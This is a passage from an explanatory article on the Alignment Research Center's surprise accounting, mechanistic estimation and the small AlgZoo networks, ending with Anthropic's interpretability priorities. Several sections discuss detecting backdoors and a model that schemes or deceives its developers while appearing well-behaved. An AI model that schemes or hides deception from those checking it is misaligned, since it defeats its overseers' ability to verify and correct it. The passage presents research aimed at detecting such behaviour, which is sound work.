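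The four cases are equally likely, so each layer turns *q* into *q*/2 + *q*²/4. Starting from 0.5, three layers give 0.3125, 0.1807 and 0.0985. The final gate also has to be an OR, which halves the result to 0.049. About one circuit in 20 always outputs TRUE, which corresponds to 4.3 bits of surprise.

This is much less than 256 bits, and less than 23 or 16. The 256-bit figure treats the outputs as independent coin flips, although a single small circuit produces all of them. The class has 2⁴⁵ equally likely circuits, so no behavior of a circuit in the class can have a surprise of more than 45 bits. In effect, the first column of Hilton's accounts compares the circuit with random circuits, while the 256-bit figure compares its outputs with random outputs. If one uses random circuits for both, the explanation "about one in 20 circuits does this" has a total surprise of 4.3 bits, which is lower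 than the total for an actual proof.

One can defend the method by pointing out that the class-wide figure is 5% for every circuit in the class, so it does not explain why this particular circuit is one of the 5%. Comparing the two halves gate by gate can show that the output must always be TRUE. This is a good reason to prefer the longer explanation, but the formula for total surprise does not include it.

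A one-in-twenty event may also be too ordinary to test the method. In a discussion of ARC's no-coincidence principle, Hilton remarks that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each should happen 1% of the time, about ten will happen by chance, and nobody should demand a reason for each. The problem is probably smaller for trained networks. Random weights hardly ever perform a task well, so a class-wide figure would leave a lot of surprise to explain.

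### What an explanation costs

Another objection is that the formula does not count the information in the heuristic estimator, so this program can contain information that belongs in the explanation. In one critic's extreme example, the explanation is a single bit that selects either the program's default guess or the measured answer. When the bit selects the measured answer, the circuit's outputs are no longer surprising, and the total is 1 bit even though the explanation explains nothing. The row for the NOTs is a milder case. To use the 15 relations, the program needs the layout of the circuit and a way to calculate how the correlation shrinks from layer to layer, and the 16 bits include neither.

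*AlgZoo* partly answers this, because ARC there counts every calculation or check with a surprising result towards the total. If each result has a surprise of 1 bit, measuring 256 outputs and finding each of them TRUE would again count as 256 bits. But the surprise depends on the baseline, and if the baseline is random circuits, all 256 results together would count as only 4.3 bits.

The surprise of an explanation can be measured in at least three ways, including description length and information gain. Description length is the number of bits it takes to write the explanation, and information gain measures how much more probable the explanation makes the circuit's actual features. The two agree on Hilton's circuit. Recording that the final gate is an OR takes one bit and raises the probability of an OR from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. Recording that two gates are of different types raises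 the probability of their actual combination from 1/4 to 1/2, which is also 1 bit. The two measures can differ in other cases, because description length depends on the notation and information gain depends on the starting probabilities.

The third reading is the amount of computation needed to get from the explanation to the estimate. This would include the layer-by-layer calculation for the NOTs, as well as the 256 runs of the circuit that the one-bit trick needs to measure the answer. But computation is measured in operations, not bits, so one could no longer simply add it to the remaining surprise.

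## Explanation as compression, and the test on trained networks

Surprise accounting resembles an older idea from statistics, that the best model of some data is the one that compresses it most. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), one imagines sending the data to somebody in two parts, first a model and then whatever the model leaves open. The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

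Total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Encoding the tosses with a fair-coin model takes 1 bit per toss, or 1,000 bits. With a model in which the coin lands heads 60% of the time, an efficient code needs only about 971 bits. The sender also has to transmit the 60% figure, but 5 bits are enough because 1,000 tosses determine it only roughly. The total is about 976 bits, so the biased-coin model gives a shorter description. With 510 heads, a biased-coin model would save only 0.3 bits on the tosses and still need 5 bits for the bias, so the fair-coin description would be shorter.

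The Bayesian information criterion expresses the same trade-off. Up to a constant factor, it is the sum of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the data under the fitted model, and ½ log₂ *n* bits (the 5 bits above) for each parameter fitted to *n* observations. ARC's post describes total surprise as very similar to this criterion. The Explanatory Virtues Framework, a 2025 proposal for judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability, also includes accuracy and simplicity among its virtues.

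When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from MDL, Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. MDL is for choosing a model, while surprise accounting is for grading explanations of an object that is already given. If the data are the 256 outputs of Hilton's 15-gate circuit, all of them TRUE, the best model under MDL is a circuit that always outputs TRUE, such as "x₁ OR (NOT x₁)". This simpler circuit compresses the outputs very well but doesn't explain why the 15-gate circuit produces them. The difference matters for safety because developers want to understand the network they have trained, not a simpler one that agrees with it on the test data.

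### Memorized facts

According to Hilton's post, a lookup table is a valid explanation of a network that has memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. For a network that adds two numbers between 0 and 99, a table of all 10,000 answers would take about 76,000 bits, since each answer is one of 199 possible sums. An explanation of how the network adds should take far fewer. But for a network that has memorized the birthdays of 200 people, a table takes about 1,700 bits, and there is probably no shorter explanation.

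The post also outlines how an algorithm might find explanations:

1. Researchers set up a generic explanation with free parameters. In the circuit, these were the choices of "same" or "different" for each pair of wires. In a real network, they might belong to a statistical model of its internal activity.
2. An algorithm adjusts these parameters step by step to minimize total surprise. It does so while the network itself is training, in order to take account of how training shaped the weights, including any hidden backdoors.
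3. Researchers use the explanation to check whether the network has the properties they want, or to flag outputs that an unusual mechanism produced.

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts the no-coincidence principle, thinks this plan is most likely to fail on memorized facts. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, not because of anything in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact. But if researchers also accept as a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, they learn nothing about whether it is deceiving them. Matolcsi knows of no way to separate the two kinds of fact.

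Looking for deeper reasons everywhere would not work either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity connects them. An algorithm that gets a better score for finding the connection could use up its compute rediscovering physics that the model never used, before it finds anything relevant to deception.

One commenter replied that training already solves a similar problem. A network learns, without being told, to memorize "Obama" but to derive that apples and pears fall from something more general, because this lowers its error. The commenter concluded that the objective for explanations should treat a fact as basic to the extent that training does. Deceptive behaviour would not count as basic, because it results from the model's own reasoning.

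Matolcsi was not convinced, arguing that training favours simple models that fit the data, which may be enough to learn about the world but does not rule out scheming. The search for explanations would have to account for scheming every time, even where this neither improves the model's performance nor simplifies anything, while ignoring other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. Matolcsi could not see what objective would do that. In the same discussion, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application can avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about has learned from real data, but expected it to become easier once researchers have a working notion of explanation for purely mathematical tasks.

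By June 2026, ARC had a partial answer. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, researchers may learn about the world from samples, because nobody has optimized the world to fool them, but they have to deduce what the model does from its weights. For example, they can count how often "Obama" follows "Barack" in the training text. Combining samples with deduction can be much more efficient than running the model on every sample. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve of known width but unknown centre, and we want the probability that it exceeds a threshold that happens to lie four standard deviations above the centre. Estimating the centre from a large sample and then calculating the tail from the curve gives a squared error about 1,800 times smaller than counting the cases above the threshold, provided that the tail has this shape.

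The rule resolves the "Obama" example and removes the need to rediscover gravity. It is harder to apply when the training data come from other AI systems, which are themselves optimized. ARC had also spent very little time on the details.

### Forty bits for ten weights

Mathematical tasks avoid the problem because they involve no facts about the world. In *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, ARC released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform such tasks. It had spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few internal values, called neurons, after each. A neuron whose value would be negative is set to zero.

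The smallest network in the family has two neurons and ten weights. It takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one, and it is wrong for about one pair in 13,000. ARC also built an ideal version by hand that is always right. One neuron holds the second number minus the first, the other holds the first minus the second, and whichever is positive identifies the smaller number.

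The trained network comes close to the ideal. Its answer depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the two inputs and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive coefficients set by the weights. The coefficients differ across six regions of the input space. In four of these, the answer is right as long as the correct one of the two coefficients is larger. The other two regions contain the pairs of nearly equal inputs, and there the coefficients have to be nearly equal too.

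ARC's explanation consists of the following checks:

- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights that connect the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 (after a rescaling that does not affect the outputs). These are 14 yes-or-no facts, so they cost 14 bits.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of the four easier regions, for 4 bits.
- That the coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions. This costs 11 bits per region, or 22 in total.

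These facts give an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Almost no surprise remains, so the total is 40 bits. ARC applies the stopping rule from Hilton's post and calls this a full understanding, because training plausibly put about 40 bits of optimization into the network. In particular, training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions nearly equal. But ARC judged that the two amounts match without measuring the optimization separately.

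The 4 bits in the middle are redundant. In each of the four easier regions only one neuron is active, so the ratio of *a*₀ to *a*₁ is the size of one of the four connecting weights. The first 14 facts already include whether that weight is larger than 1. Hilton does not count checks whose results follow from earlier ones, so the total should be 36 bits. The lower total does not weaken the claim of full understanding, but the error shows how easy it is to miscount by hand, even with ten weights.

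ARC does not think this method would work for much deeper networks, because it examines the regions one by one and their number grows exponentially with depth. The explanation would soon need more bits than the weights take up, and the size of the weights limits how much optimization training can have put into the network.

### Where the understanding runs out

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network. They believe they more or less fully understand it, though they are less sure than in the first case.

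The third has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for neurons with recognizable roles. One holds approximately the largest number seen so far, not counting the latest. Another holds any amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a running maximum, and in two of these the maximum leaves out one particular earlier number. Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time.

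But the handmade network has 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's 16 do not correspond to any of them. Most of the 11 neurons that the researchers had not decoded are densely connected, with no small group that can be studied separately. The descriptions of the other five are only approximate, and the researchers did not work out how the errors add up. So they could recognize parts of the algorithm but could not deduce from the weights that the network would be about 95% accurate.

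ARC posted this as a challenge, and two readers responded in the comments. One found a simple formula that accounts for 99% of the variation in four of the neurons, but had not looked at ten others. The second found that the network makes no mistakes when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers. They also found that disabling almost any neuron hurts accuracy a lot, and described how the network's internal state moves along a spiral that encodes positions. When asked whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed, the second reader reported getting close, but neither reader posted an estimate there.

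### Competing with random sampling

ARC now mostly judges the numerical output of a heuristic explanation, which it later called a mechanistic estimate, by its squared error for a given amount of computation. The challenge does not require a low total surprise. A mechanistic method has to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random sequences and counting the right answers typically gives an estimate about 0.2 percentage points away from its true accuracy. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many versions of the network, which one can make by adding noise to the weights.

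The three networks compare as follows:

| Weights | Accuracy | Fully understood? | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | yes | much more efficient |
| 32 | 98.5% | more or less | roughly equal |
| 432 | 95.3% | no | no adequate estimate |

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) matching sampling principle, stated in *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), is the conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, provided that it receives a suitable explanation of the weights. The explanation may be about as long as the weights. If the estimator uses as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is sampling's average squared error for the same amount of computation.

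ARC gives an example of why this might be true. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs TRUE 49% of the time, although a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose this is because only ten of the bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give TRUE. An explanation that identifies the ten bits lets the estimator check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. If the estimator can check only half of them, it assumes the rest are split evenly and still does slightly better than sampling.

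Stated this way, the principle has the same loophole as surprise accounting, since the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring answers to many questions about the same network. It divides the input into two parts, and the estimator has to predict the average output over the second part for a random choice of the first. A short explanation can't contain all the answers. ARC has not managed to define "mechanistic", so that term remains informal.

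ARC prefers the new test partly because it is easier to work with. Squared error can be measured directly, whereas total surprise depends on a reference class, and the stopping rule requires an estimate of how much optimization went into the network. The new test still involves a reference class, because it averages over a chosen set of networks, but networks trained from different random seeds are a natural choice. ARC also regards matching sampling as easier than full understanding, though it would still consider a method that matches sampling for the 432-weight network a major breakthrough.

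The new test is also closer to the intended use. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with a few million runs in total, and multiply the results.

### Progress on untrained networks

So far ARC has beaten sampling mainly on random objects. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights, as it is before training, without running the network. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, layer by layer. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.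 Hilton compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to follow the network through training, which he expects to be much harder.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives similar results for other problems, including random logical formulas and random matrices, but again for nothing that has been trained. In 2025 ARC also reported substantial progress, though not a solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the final layer.

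For a while, ARC also hoped that mechanistic estimators could beat sampling, not just match it. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*N* for *N* samples, so its sum over *N* grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator can always keep the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) confirm this for several problems in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, but also give a counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a mechanistic estimator can do as well as sampling.

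### Compression again

An estimator for trained networks needs a written explanation of their structure. ARC's best guess in the *Mike's-Eye View* is that this explanation will take the form of a kind of compression. The idea starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Anything unusual about a network shortens this program. For example, it takes 45 bits to specify one of the circuits in Hilton's reference class. If one circuit in 20 always outputs TRUE, a circuit of that kind can be specified by its position in a list of only such circuits, which saves about 4 bits.

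This saving explains nothing, because making the list means testing every circuit. ARC therefore wants to limit the computation as well as the length. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program could reproduce the network from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but running it would mean repeating the training. Longer programs might do this faster. The idea is still speculative, but ARC suggests that a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the last, might be the right way to describe a network's structure.

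In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director separates two bets behind the agenda. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and the director gives this less than even odds. The director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, while Matolcsi put the chance close to zero.

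Other researchers have moved away from complete explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into parts people can interpret. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so it is urgent to monitor their internal activity directly. The team also investigates why models misbehaved in particular incidents.

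ARC still aims for a complete explanation but no longer expects people to understand it. An explanation could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. Anthropic's approach can help with models in use today, even if much about them remains unexplained. ARC's approach would cover failures that nobody has yet observed, but it does not yet work on a trained network with 432 weights.
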